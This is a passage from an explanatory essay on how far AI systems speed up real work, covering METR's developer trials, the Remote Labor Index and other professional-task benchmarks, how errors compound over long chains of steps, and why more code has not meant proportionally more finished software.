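Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the estimate corrects for the fact that the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

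Becker and colleagues looked for causes in surveys and screen recordings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers reported that the models did not use knowledge that regular contributors take for granted. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the models' suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time. These are likely explanations, but the trial was too small to measure them separately.

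In early tests on some of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules. A project maintainer would send such code back even if it passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include zero.

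METR believes the true savings were probably larger than measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. If AI saves 5 percent of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60 percent on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 32.5 percent. But if the programmer submits only the first half, the measured saving is 5 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

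*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* re-analysed the data with deliberately generous allowances for the missing tasks and programmers, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 6 percent to 20 percent. Many users report far larger speed-ups, but the trial used the tools of late 2025 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

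### Whole projects for paying clients

Programming is unusual because developers have trained models heavily on it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound effects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

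In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public results table, has since added newer models:

| Agent | Projects completed (%) |
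|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |

The top score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but part of the rise came from a better set-up. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a limit of $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. These three also worked in a loop with a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 completed about 38 of the 240 projects, or 16 percent, and sampling error alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 21 percent.

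Results were more favourable in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the quality of the models' work was improving roughly in a straight line and that the best models were approaching the experts. Mazeika and colleagues say their own results differ because GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, while their index requires complete projects in many file formats.

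Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* falls between the two. It consists of 122 professional tasks with checkable results, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent of them. The model's average score was 77.4 percent, so it apparently did much of the work correctly on many tasks it failed. Partly correct work may be of little value to a client if finding the errors takes as long as doing the job.

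The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Noticing this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents do badly. The same weakness limits reinforcement learning on this kind of work.

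All of these tests leave out much of a normal job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Even a perfect score would not show that a system could do a designer's whole job, since finding out what the client wants may be the hardest part.

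### Errors over long chains

Many jobs consist of long chains of steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that every token a language model produces has some chance of taking the answer off course, so long answers should almost always fail. He thinks general AI will need a different design, one that learns how the physical world works and plans with that knowledge.

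Results since then have undermined the argument about tokens. Reasoning models get more answers right by writing thousands of tokens, and METR's time horizon grew from seconds to at least 16 hours. LeCun also holds that text prediction gives a poor understanding of the physical world, but success at programming and mathematics does little to test that claim.

The table also supports an argument for fast progress. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lets a model complete chains ten times as long with the same chance of success. A gain that looks small on short tasks can therefore make much longer ones possible.

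Real errors, however, are not independent. A model that runs its code and sees it fail can repair the mistake. If it fixes nine of every ten errors, an error rate of 1 percent per step becomes 0.1 percent, and success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Errors can also make later errors more likely. A model that misreads its instructions at the start may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong result, and its own earlier text may reinforce the misreading.

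Some tasks are also beyond a model, whatever their length. If a model always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, its success rate is 80 percent for short and long tasks alike. Results on the Remote Labor Index look somewhat like this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours.

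METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, lie somewhere in between. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of failure per minute, its 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model failed short tasks more often than a constant chance of failure would predict, and its fitted success curve falls more slowly on long tasks. Multiplying a model's success rates on one-hour tasks is therefore not a reliable way to calculate its success rate on a month-long project.

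The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader case about reliability in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), arguing that neural networks are good enough for rough results but too unpredictable when mistakes are serious. Progress has continued since then, contrary to the title, but his concern about reliability still applies, since GPT-5 thinking made some major factual errors even with web search. The best argument against Marcus is that error rates keep falling, but users who can't spot the errors still have to check every response.

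### From more code to more output

Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so other changes in the companies may explain part of the growth.

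Finished software has increased much less than code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if all the code were good. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before:

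new time = 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77  
releases in the same time = 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 times as many

Even if writing code took no time, the developer could release only 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6 times as much software. Output would rise much further only if AI also sped up the design, review and testing. The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to fit, and the developers may also have written code that added little.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see such delays as normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are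 dangerous.

The best reply is that AI needs less new equipment, since most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and that AI developers' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Revenue shows that customers want the tools, but it doesn't measure how much more those customers produce. Adoption could also be slow even if general systems exist, because a system could be capable of most intellectual work for years before employers let it do that work.

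AI research may be an exception to slow adoption, because developers can use their own systems immediately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers for the AI conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Still, these results are a reason for caution about the argument that AI will supply its own missing abilities. For that, AI would have to produce research good enough to act on as well as working code.
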